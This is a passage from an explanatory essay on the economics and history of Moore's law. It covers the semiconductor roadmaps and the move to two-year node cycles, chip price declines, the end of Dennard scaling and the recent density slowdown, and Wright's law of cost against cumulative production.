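| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 gigabits | 700 mm² | $3.60 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 gigabits | 1,000 mm² | $3.50 |

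In the row for 1998, the usual fourfold rise per generation takes a chip from 64 to 256 megabits. Cutting the smallest feature from 0.35 to 0.25 micrometers fits (0.35 ÷ 0.25)², or about 1.96, times as many components into the same area. Enlarging the chip from 200 to 320 square millimeters gives another factor of 1.6. Together these give a factor of about 3.1, so the remaining factor of about 1.3 has to come from better design, which Moore called "cleverness" in 1975.

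The row also sets a limit on cost. Processing 3.2 square centimeters of silicon at $3.80 per square centimeter costs $12.16, compared with $7.80 for the 1995 chip. These figures leave out packaging, testing and the cost of defective chips. The new chip costs 56 percent more to process but holds four times as many bits, so the processing cost per bit falls by about 61 percent.

The working groups then allotted 35 percent of the processing cost to lithography, 25 percent to wiring and etching, 20 percent to cleaning, 15 percent to furnaces and related equipment, and 5 percent to measurement. For 1998, the lithography share comes to $1.33 per square centimeter. A lithography company reading the roadmap in 1993 could therefore see that in five years its customers would want to print 0.25-micrometer lines at about that price.

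Many organizations planned around these numbers. SEMATECH matched its own programs to the roadmap, and the federal government used it to help decide which chip research to fund. Spencer and Seidel wrote that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written, and the date in the 1998 row did turn out to be too late.

### From three years to two

Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it after a feature size, now usually in nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), so the 0.25-micrometer generation is the 250-nanometer node. For decades, nodes had arrived about three years apart. In 1992 SEMATECH, under Spencer, adopted a long-range plan to cut the interval to two years.

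The table compares the schedule in the 1994 roadmap with the dates that followed, which come from Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) and his earlier paper.

| Node | Year in the 1994 roadmap | Year it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometers | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometers | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometers | 2004 | 2001 |

By 2001 the industry was three years ahead of a schedule that many experts had considered too ambitious. A change this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pace is a fixed property of silicon. SEMATECH had also set the two-year goal before firms achieved it, so Flamm was not simply looking for a cause afterward. At a workshop a few years later, Spencer asked why the industry had chosen two years. He had no clear answer, beyond a sense that a group of companies had discussed it and "decided it was possible and therefore desirable."

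But chipmakers cannot have moved to a two-year cycle simply by following the published roadmap. The 1994 edition still predicted three-year intervals, and firms beat it. The 1997 edition predicted two-year intervals, and firms kept to them. The 1999 edition predicted a return to a slower cycle, but firms introduced the 130-nanometer node on the two-year schedule anyway.

More likely, each firm treated the published date as the latest it could safely arrive and tried to be earlier. This agrees with Moore's view that firms shortened the cycle to get ahead of one another. The planning work may still have made the shorter cycle possible, because a chipmaker cannot introduce a node early if the suppliers of coatings, lenses and etching machines are not ready. Flamm suggests that the announcement itself may instead have caused much of the speed-up. When a large group of chipmakers set specific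 targets, suppliers had good reason to believe that the cycle would speed up, and they invested accordingly. He thinks it may be impossible to separate the two effects.

New competitors could also have caused the acceleration without any roadmap. Korean firms had become major producers by the mid-1990s, and Taiwanese firms were growing fast. The roadmap covered the whole American industry and soon the world's, so no comparable group of leading chipmakers worked without it.

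Flamm compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies. After allowing for differences between firms and for industry conditions, he found that membership had about zero effect on how much a company spent on research relative to its sales. But the consortium could have succeeded even if its members had spent less, because firms that share results avoid repeating one another's work and can make faster progress on the same budget.

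### What happened to prices

If new nodes arrive faster, chips should also become cheaper faster. Flamm estimated how much faster with a short formula:

cost per component = processing cost per unit of area × chip area ÷ components per chip

He treated the processing cost of each square centimeter of good silicon as roughly constant, because larger wafers and better yields had offset the rising cost of equipment. Each node halves the area per component, while the number of components on a memory chip quadruples. Without better design, the chip would therefore double in area and the cost per component would halve. Designers saved space, so the area of memory chips grew by a factor of only about 1.4 with each generation. The table gives the annual fall in cost per component under each assumption.

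| Growth in chip area per generation | New node every three years | New node every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (no design improvement) | 21% | 29% |
| 1.4 times (the historical rate) | 30% | 41% |
| No growth | 37% | 50% |

The historical row fits the price data well up to 1995. Quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. Some agreement was likely because Flamm had used memory chips to set the figure of 1.4, but the price data came from the market, not from his formula. The formula implies that moving to two-year nodes should raise the annual price decline from about 30 to about 41 percent.

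The actual change was much larger. The break comes in the last quarter of 1995.

| Product | Annual price fall before late 1995 | Annual price fall afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 11.9% (from 1991) | 64.0% (to 1998) |
| Microprocessors | 47.0% (from 1993) | 61.6% (to 1999) |

Prices began to fall faster at about the time expected from the new cycle, but the speedup was far too large for the cycle to explain. Even if chips did not grow, Flamm's formula gives a fall of only 50 percent a year. He attributes much of the excess to temporary causes, including swings in demand, stronger competition, shorter product lives, and the move of some products to newer manufacturing technology.

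Memory prices show the effect of demand most clearly. Spencer pointed out that they hardly fell between 1992 and 1995, while the industry's sales roughly tripled and memory makers earned large profits. Manufacturers then had too much capacity, and prices collapsed. The 11.9 percent fall was therefore unusually slow and the 64.0 percent fall unusually fast. Flamm later put the average price decline for DRAM between 1991 and 1999 at 34.5 percent a year, between the formula's rates for three-year and two-year nodes.

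His figures for simpler devices support the same conclusion. Diode prices rose by 4.3 percent a year from 1991 to 1995, then fell by 9.0 percent a year until 1999. Power transistor prices fell by 0.8 percent a year in the first period and 10.3 percent a year in the second. These devices benefit much less from the finest lines than memory chips do, so the new nodes probably do not explain these price changes. A general change in the market seems more likely, and it would have affected memory chips and microprocessors too.

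Chip prices had also fallen rapidly before. Between 1975 and 1985, with no industry roadmap, memory prices fell by 40.4 percent a year and microprocessor prices by 37.5 percent. Flamm suggests that better Japanese manufacturing, partly a result of the VLSI program, may have lowered processing costs in those years. From 1985 to 1994 the declines slowed to 19.9 percent a year for memory and 26.7 percent for microprocessors, during a period of trade disputes and, toward the end, a surge in demand for personal computers.

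Flamm doubted that annual price falls of more than 60 percent could continue. He expected the long-run rate to settle above 40 percent, faster than before 1995 but far slower than in the late 1990s. In 2009 he reported that microprocessor prices had fallen much more slowly between 2003 and 2005, after processors ran into limits on power and heat, and that the decline had then picked up again.

Flamm also estimated how much of the fall in microprocessor prices the faster cycle had caused. About half of the fall came from cheaper manufacturing, and the rest from better designs and other causes, possibly including lower profit margins. The move to two-year nodes accounted for between one-sixth and one-third of the manufacturing half, or 8 to 17 percent of the total. This estimate is somewhat low because smaller transistors are also faster, and Flamm counted the extra speed as a design improvement.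 He calls the contribution significant but not predominant.

Node dates are therefore better evidence of a change in slope than prices. They show a clear and lasting change from three years between nodes to two, while prices also reflect a boom and a glut.

### Why firms could not slow down

Introducing new nodes faster was expensive, and some people in the industry repeatedly asked for a return to the three-year cycle to improve profits. Roadmaps from the period often predicted that the slower pace would return in a few years, but it had not returned by the time Flamm wrote in 2009. He calls the situation a "technology treadmill." A firm gains no advantage by slowing down if its competitors do the same, but it may lose heavily if they keep up the faster pace.

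A made-up example shows how much a chipmaker's pace depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose that two chipmakers each choose between introducing a new node every two years and every three. The table shows one firm's annual profit.

| | Competitor takes two years | Competitor takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes two years | 7 | 9 |
| Firm takes three years | 2 | 10 |

If both firms slow down, each earns 10 and neither wants to change. If both stay fast, each earns only 7, but neither wants to slow down alone because its profit would drop to 2. Both outcomes are stable. With these numbers, a firm expects to earn more by staying fast if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its competitor will too.

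Like the depositors in Merton's bank, each chipmaker made a choice that depended on what it expected the others to do. The pace of chipmaking could be self-fulfilling in this sense, since the same technology and customers could support more than one speed. These expectations also explain why the 1999 roadmap failed to slow anyone down. A company does not believe its competitors will wait just because a roadmap gives a date, and a binding promise to wait might have broken antitrust law.

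To speed up, chipmakers had to trust that suppliers would have the tools ready, which SEMATECH could help arrange. Slowing down instead required them to trust competitors not to take their customers.

Software companies may have added to the pressure. Schaller cites Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who counted 27,000 lines of code in the first version of the company's word processor and about 2 million by the mid-1990s. Programmers wrote larger programs because they expected faster computers, and those programs then needed faster computers to run. Schaller calls this feedback a hypothesis that still needed testing. If it is right, slowing down would have cost chipmakers more, because their customers had come to expect the next improvement.

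### Legislation, a sales tool, or a property of materials

David Brock's comparison of Moore's law to legislation fits the 1990s very well. Leading companies met, debated a schedule, and published it because it was useful to them all. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because only customers punished a firm for missing a roadmap date, and firms could ignore the roadmap when it was too slow.

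Mody argues that the chief executives and roadmap managers who seem to control the pace of chipmaking are largely locked into it, because they believe that their collaborators and competitors are locked in. Each person helps to maintain Moore's law but experiences it as imposed from outside. In a 1996 interview that Schaller quotes, Moore similarly called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because everyone in the industry recognized that firms that left the curve would fall behind.

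In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beating competitors. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other firms developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established the roadmaps to set the direction and speed of innovation, and Lécuyer argues that managing them helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

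Moore chaired both the trade association's technology committee and the 1992 planning workshop, which supports Lécuyer's account. His 1965 article was also partly an argument for buying integrated circuits. But it is harder to believe that he designed the law for all these purposes from the beginning, since by his own account nobody was planning a business around it even in 1975. Intel also could not impose a schedule on Samsung or NEC. It influenced suppliers and competitors by persuading them that the schedule was realistic. Lécuyer's account is strongest for the years when Intel led the industry's planning and had a great deal to gain from suppliers' investment.

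Kevin Kelly thinks such people had much less influence than they supposed. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues from the regularity of the trend. He writes that chips improved at the same rate for 50 years without interruption, and that the line could not be straighter if a tyrant had engineered it (quoted in the 2009 blog post *Exponential Growth*). Since no one was in charge, he infers that the technology itself determined the path.

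The record does not support that degree of regularity. Manufacturers fell well below the curve in the late 1960s, the doubling time for components changed in the 1970s, and the interval between nodes fell from three years to two in the 1990s. *On the inevitability of Moore's Law*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes Kelly's remark that money or laws can vary the rate to some degree. Since he accepts some human influence, he and Brock and Mody disagree mostly about how large it is.

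Kelly's other argument, summarized in Techdirt's *On The Inevitability Of Exponential Progress In Technology*, is harder to dismiss. DNA sequencing, magnetic storage, bandwidth and pixel density have all improved along steady exponential curves, and Kelly regards each case as separate. If many technologies improve this way without a figure like Moore or a consortium like SEMATECH, a roadmap can hardly be the general explanation.

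The trends in disks and chips may not be as separate as Kelly thinks, though. Spencer said that the price of hard-disk storage had been falling by about 50 percent a year, faster than chip prices, and attributed this largely to price pressure from memory chips. If so, the disk industry was improving partly to keep up with the chip industry. Kelly also reports an explanation from the engineer Mark Kryder that has nothing to do with materials. Companies take one to two years to design, test and manufacture an improvement, and most engineers can deliver a twofold improvement in that time but not a fivefold or tenfold one. Kelly objects that engineers in many other fields work under similar conditions without producing exponential growth.

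Materials matter because they determine which technologies can keep improving when engineers push them. Silicon chips happened to be one of these, since for a long time smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and also used less power. In a passage that Schaller quotes, Carver Mead, who named Moore's law, says that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going." Mead and others then calculated how small transistors could become and found plenty of room to shrink them. If they had found little room, the belief would probably not have spread so far.

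Material limits evidently allowed both a three-year and a two-year cycle. Within that range, competition and coordination seem to have set the pace, and firms' beliefs about each other were important to both. The evidence does not show that the industry could have chosen any pace. The two-year cycle was a third shorter than the three-year cycle, and the advisory committee's more radical plan to skip a generation never won the industry's support.

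The roadmap's later history also suggests that agreement among chipmakers could sustain the pace only while smaller transistors were worth making. In 1998 the American association joined its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to make the roadmap international, and by 2003 its working groups had ties to 936 companies. No other advanced industry, Flamm wrote, had all its major producers coordinating the timing of new manufacturing technology in such detail. In 2014 the committee reorganized its 17 working groups around seven topics. Only one, "More Moore," was about continuing to shrink the standard transistor. The last edition came out in 2016, when most people in the industry accepted that the old pace was ending.

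## Dennard scaling and the slowdown of Moore's law

For decades, chipmakers had a physical reason to shrink transistors as well as a commercial one. A smaller transistor switched faster and used less power, so engineers could put twice as many on a chip without making it hotter. Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who invented DRAM, and several colleagues worked out the rules behind this in the early 1970s. The rules, called Dennard scaling, are an input-output relation. They give the effect of shrinking a transistor by a certain factor but don't specify when it will shrink. Moore's law benefited from them for about thirty years.

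### Shrinking everything together

A transistor on a chip has a short channel of silicon between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator. Current flows through the channel when the voltage on the gate rises above the threshold voltage. Shortening the channel without changing anything else makes the transistor turn on too easily, because the voltage at the drain weakens the gate's control over the channel.

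Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, avoided this by dividing the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor k. They multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms, which control how silicon conducts, by k. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and so does the speed of the electrons.

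Each transistor then takes up 1/k² of the area and carries 1/k of the current. Its capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt, also falls by a factor of k. The switching delay is voltage × capacitance ÷ current, so it falls to 1/k of its previous value. The power is voltage × current, so it falls to 1/k². With k² times as many transistors in the same area, the power per unit area does not change.

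The usual 30 percent shrink per generation makes k about 1.4.

| Quantity | Rule | For k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, runs at 2 gigahertz (two billion clock cycles per second) and uses 50 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size could have 196 million transistors and run at 2.8 gigahertz while still using 50 watts.

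Dennard's group tested the rules by building transistors of two sizes, with k = 5. The smaller design had a channel one micrometer long instead of five. When they divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five, its curves closely matched those of the smaller one. They thought the match was so close partly by luck, since they could not measure the channel lengths precisely.

They also found that signals take as long to cross a shrunken wire as the original, because the wire's resistance rises as its capacitance falls. The small current that a transistor leaks when switched off also does not shrink as the rules require.

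### Why the voltage stopped falling

Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, and how steeply it grows depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard's group considered lowering the temperature by the same factor k. A chip designed for 300 kelvin (27°C) would then have to run at 214 kelvin (−59°C) one generation later. They rejected the idea, partly because cooling also changes how easily electrons move through silicon, and wrote that engineers must accept that this behavior "does not scale as desired." Their main concern was memory chips, which lose data when charge leaks away.

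For about thirty years leakage was too small to matter much in processors. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) describes how that changed. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts multiplies leakage by ten. For example, dividing a 0.4-volt threshold by 1.4 lowers it by 114 millivolts, so each transistor leaks about 14 times as much. By the 90-nanometer generation, leakage was a significant part of a fast chip's power, and lowering both the threshold and the supply voltage again would have increased the total power needed for the same performance. Lowering only the supply voltage would have made the transistors slower. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons were tunneling through it.

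The industry had never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. In 2005 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues showed in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage of microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four chip generations. This was possible because chipmakers had switched to circuits that used about a tenth of the power. The voltage then fell roughly in step with feature size until about the 130-nanometer generation. Designers also raised clock speeds about twofold per generation, instead of the 1.4-fold the rules predicted, by giving each clock cycle less work to do. Power per unit area rose 30-fold, so chips could tolerate little more heat when the voltage stopped falling.

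If the voltage stays constant and engineers shrink everything else as before, each transistor switches faster but uses the same power. The number of transistors per unit area still rises by a factor of k², so heat per unit area does too, nearly doubling with every generation for k = 1.4.

### More transistors, but hardly any faster

The effect on clock speeds was abrupt. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that they stopped rising around 2003 or 2004, and some later processors ran slower than their predecessors. He also found that the performance of Intel desktop processors on standard benchmark tasks, such as compiling code and searching gene sequences, grew by about 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Growth fell to about 33 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, and to 17 percent from 2005 to 2016.

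New generations continued to arrive about every two years, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Several slower cores can do more work for the same power than one fast core, but only if programmers can divide the work among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it only 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018, because of heat, up to half the cores on a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment.

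Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted as transistors were added. That is probably right for the decades before 2004, but component counts kept rising for years afterward without Dennard scaling, as designers slowed clocks and switched off parts of the chip. The loss of Dennard scaling did make additional transistors less useful.

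Dennard scaling was much closer to a law of nature than Moore's law, but it stopped holding first. Its rules assumed that leakage was negligible, and transistors eventually became too small for that to be true. The physics of silicon had not changed, and chipmakers still wanted faster clocks. Thirty years of rising clock speeds gave little warning of the end. The 1974 paper's remarks about leakage gave readers a reason to expect it, but no date. A relation between inputs and outputs can hold regardless of when it is tested or what anyone believes, and still apply only over a limited range of inputs.

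### The end of the two-year cycle

Chipmakers could still try to keep up the growth in component counts by spending more and organizing better. Intel was probably the company most committed to doing so. In 2007 it gave its two-year schedule the marketing name "tick-tock", with a new manufacturing generation one year and a new processor design the next. It introduced the 22-nanometer generation in 2012 and the 14-nanometer generation in 2014. Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report. When Flamm wrote in 2018, the company did not expect to sell 10-nanometer processors before the end of that year, so the interval between generations had grown to about four years.

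Costs had begun to fall less reliably even earlier. Chipmakers used to offset more expensive processing by moving to larger silicon wafers, but the move Intel had expected at the 22-nanometer generation never happened. Companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that transistors at this generation cost more than before. The graphics chip designers Nvidia and AMD skipped it and stayed at 28 nanometers for five years.

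Prices also pointed to a slowdown. The US government's index of microprocessor prices fell by almost 50 percent a year from 1999 to 2004, by about 11 percent a year from 2007 to 2011, and by 3 percent a year from 2011 to early 2015. Prices are indirect evidence, since a dominant company can stop passing its savings on to customers. But the prices of memory chips, which several firms sell, show a similar change. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by about 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then hardly changed for five years.

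Intel's cost figures were the main evidence against a slowdown. In 2015 it told investors that its cost per transistor was falling faster with the latest generation, at about 19 percent a year. However, a 2012 slide had shown the decline slowing, from around 30 percent a year to 18 percent. The 2015 slide revised the figures for earlier years, so that costs after 2001 appeared to have fallen by only 12 to 18 percent a year. Flamm thinks Intel had probably stopped counting the transistors on its actual chips and started using a theoretical area per transistor, which ignores the space taken up by wiring. He also accepts that Intel's costs could really have fallen faster than its competitors', because it made so many chips.

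### What each new generation costs

Scale matters because chip factories are expensive. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. By 2021 the most advanced factories cost up to $20 billion. A company that writes off a $20 billion factory over five years has to recover $4 billion a year. That adds about $3,300 to the cost of each wafer if the factory processes 1.2 million a year, and about $6,700 if it processes half as many. Designing a chip has also become more expensive. Flamm cites an estimate that an advanced design cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014.

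Rising fixed costs probably also weakened the competition that had kept chipmakers to their schedule. Fewer firms can afford a new generation of chips when each attempt costs billions, and by 2011 three companies accounted for 80 to 90 percent of DRAM sales.

The cost of research rose as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree (method explained in an earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The result, the "effective number of researchers", is the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. The OECD stresses that this is not a head count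 because readers often take it for one.

They then defined research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by this effective number of researchers. Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year, and they assumed this rate stayed constant from 1971 to 2014. The 18-fold rise in the effective number of researchers therefore meant an 18-fold fall in productivity, or about 6.8 percent a year. Any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

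The estimated rise in research depends on which research counts, since companies such as Intel also do research that has little to do with packing in more transistors. When they counted only the share of each company's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the rise was 8-fold. A broader measure gave 26-fold. Intel alone gave 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the growth of one company that accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The biggest risk is that they missed some early spending by firms that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise. They tried to include such firms, and even an 8-fold increase is large.

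At the productivity of 2014, the research effort of 1971 would have increased density by only about 2 percent a year, or one doubling every 36 years. This is not a good estimate of what would have happened if spending had never grown. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly partly because the industry was rapidly using up the easier ideas. With less research, progress would have been slower and more of those ideas would have been left.

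Moore's law looks like a steady trend over time because companies kept increasing their research spending. Belief in the law could have helped persuade them to do so, and Bloom and colleagues note that research programs often treated the doubling as a target. But the growing market for computers would have justified much of the spending anyway, and Bloom and colleagues' data cannot separate the effect of belief from that of the market.

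### Has density really slowed?

Some people in the industry deny that Moore's law has broken down. Their best argument is that critics confuse it with Dennard scaling. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, argued in *Moore's Law is not Dead* that the law concerns the number of transistors in a given area, not clock speed. On this view, computers have improved since the 2000s because designers have had more transistors to work with.

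The argument is sound but incomplete. Density did keep rising long after clock speeds stalled, but according to Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, it takes more than three years to double. Zhang also warns that transistor counts per chip can make progress look faster than it is, because chips have grown larger and some products combine several pieces of silicon in one package. This may be why transistor counts on the largest chips have stayed close to doubling every two years.

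Zhang proposes replacing the exponential with a curve whose growth rate gradually falls. The logarithm of density rises as t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is only about 14 percent less steep in 2022 than in 1975, which would lengthen a two-year doubling to about 2.3 years. That change is too small to account for the slowdown that Zhang himself reports.

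*The pace of progress, 4 years later* is useful evidence of a slowdown because its author had defended the trend in 2021, finding density growth surprisingly steady and arguing that the supposed physical limits left plenty of room. Four years later, TSMC's 3-nanometer generation had increased the density of the densest chips by only about 35 percent. The memory cells that processors use for fast storage were no smaller than in the 5-nanometer generation, and the next generation was expected to improve their density by just under 20 percent. The successor to the industry's international roadmap had also pushed back one target for wire spacing from 2028 to 2033.

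The author concluded that the evidence "favours Moore hitting issues," but noted that density had often been about this far below the trend just before a major new generation. The roadmap may have been delayed because engineers ran into a limit, or because they found easier ways to save space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

In October 2026 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey released early results from a new processor database compiled with colleagues at MIT. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) compares the average number of transistors on processors released each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing." Averaging across each year's processors reduces the influence of a few exceptionally large chips.

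### Slower progress in a boom

TSMC's plans also imply slower growth. According to the industry website SemiWiki, TSMC expects its A14 generation, due in 2028, to fit about 1.2 times as many logic transistors into the same area as its 2-nanometer generation. At that pace, density would take about eleven years to double if the two generations are three years apart. Under Dennard's rules, density increased 1.96 times in one generation. A14 should also run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Under Dennard's rules, transistors ran 40 percent faster and used half the power at the same time.

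TSMC still plans yearly process versions with small improvements for phones and personal computers, and larger steps every two years for AI and other high-performance chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. One of these larger steps, A16, has slipped to 2027. Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most major chipmakers, has a roadmap to 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). It depends partly on new transistors and on redesigning the small blocks of circuitry that chips repeat. Such roadmaps are plans, and those of the 1990s got dates wrong even when the industry was doing well.

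TechInsights' *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* quotes Carver Mead as saying that Moore's law "is really about people's belief in the future" and their willingness to work toward it. The AI boom is a good test of this idea because the industry has rarely had so much money or such strong reasons to expect demand. In January 2026, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reported that chipmakers could not build factories fast enough for their customers, yet improvements in density, power use and cost had "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research efforts. This suggests that belief and money are not enough to speed up the trend.

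The cost of each component, which Moore started with, is now the weakest part of the trend. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* calculates that inflation of 4 percent a year raises costs by 8.2 percent over two years. If density rises by only 7 percent in that time, each transistor costs about 1 percent more, even before counting the added cost of a more complex process. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the consulting firm Creative Strategies, finds that the cost per transistor was roughly flat for years but is now rising with TSMC's 2-nanometer and A16 generations. Chip designers are moving to the new generations anyway, because buyers of AI chips will pay more for better performance.

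## Wright's law: does progress follow time or production?

Graphs of Moore's law usually plot the cost of a component against the year. The line would look about as straight if they plotted cost against the number of components the industry has made so far. Wright, an aircraft engineer, published graphs of cost against cumulative production almost thirty years before Moore's first forecast.

The mass production of cars made Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, curious about how quantity would affect the cost of airplanes. In 1936 he published graphs of cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line. The data were thin, with one series covering fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina in *Learning by New Experiences*. Later researchers found the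 same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors.

Wright's law is a power law:

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, Z is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), and b is the scaling exponent. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls 20 percent per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

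| Units made so far | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 8 | 3 | 51 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 1.2 |

Wright's law predicts unit cost from cumulative production alone, so a factory that takes a year to make a thousand units should reach the same cost as one that takes ten years.

Most people now state the law for the latest unit, as above, but Wright's hypothesis was about the average labor cost of all the airplanes made so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. If the second airplane brings the average down from 100 to 80, the two together cost 160, so the second cost 60. After many units, the cost of the latest unit falls by the same percentage as the average with each doubling of total production, and in this example it is about 68 percent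 of the average.

Wright thought that costs fell because workers became more skilled, design changes interrupted them less often, larger batches spread machine setup time over more airplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had given almost the same reasons for the productivity of a pin factory, where the cause was the size of the operation. Wright did not call his graph a learning curve, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts only one of Wright's explanations as clearly about learning. The others fit economies of scale just as well.

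The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, made much stronger claims in the 1960s. In a 1968 passage that Thompson quotes, it wrote that costs fall by 20 to 30 percent with every doubling of cumulative production and that the decline "goes on in time without limit." BCG's *The Experience Curve* credits semiconductors with the evidence for the idea, since the many kinds of chip had differed in how fast they grew and how fast their prices fell. The experience curve and Moore's law therefore rest partly on the same industry's record.

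### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed how a cost curve can produce a steady trend over time even when time is not one of its variables. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Start with Wright's law, c = c₁ × Z^(−b).
2. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, so that Z(t) = Z₀ × e^(rt), where Z₀ is the amount made before the clock starts.
3. Put this into Wright's law, which gives c(t) = c₁ × Z₀^(−b) × e^(−brt).
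4. The part before the last factor does not change with time. It is the cost at the start, so cost falls exponentially at the rate m = b × r.

With the 20 percent curve, a product whose cumulative production doubles every two years gets 20 percent cheaper every two years, or about 11 percent each year. This is the formula y(t) = f(x(t)) again, with Wright's law as f and cumulative production as x.

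The algebra also works backward. If costs fall exponentially and production grows exponentially, for whatever reasons, a graph of cost against cumulative production will be a power law with b = m ÷ r, even if production had no effect on cost. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of learning in which three different mechanisms generate curves of the same shape.

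In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) checked the identity for 51 products by measuring all three numbers separately. The rates below are continuous annual rates, so 0.5 means multiplying or dividing by e^0.5, or about 1.65, each year.

| Product | Fall in cost, m | Growth of cumulative production, r | m ÷ r | b, fitted directly |
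|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The last two columns agree closely except for wind turbines, whose production was erratic. The cost of transistors fell by 39 percent a year while cumulative production grew by 79 percent a year, which means that cost fell by 44 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. The yearly rate and the rate per doubling describe the same 38 years of data, and differ only in what they imply would have happened to cost if firms had made fewer transistors.

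### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum and transistors. They used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production. A generalized form of Moore's law made cost depend on the year. Wright's law, tested with and without a one-year lag, made it depend on cumulative production. Goddard's law made it depend on annual production, as one would expect if only economies of scale lowered costs. The other two formulas were combinations of these.

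The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each one to the data up to a past date, used it to forecast costs at a later date, and measured the percentage error. They repeated this for every possible pair of dates.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse over short periods, which suggests that past production carries some information that current production lacks. Moore's law fell behind Wright's over long periods, but the difference was only borderline significant at the usual 5 percent level. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. The forecasts were imprecise. For home solar electricity in 2020, the researchers predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents.

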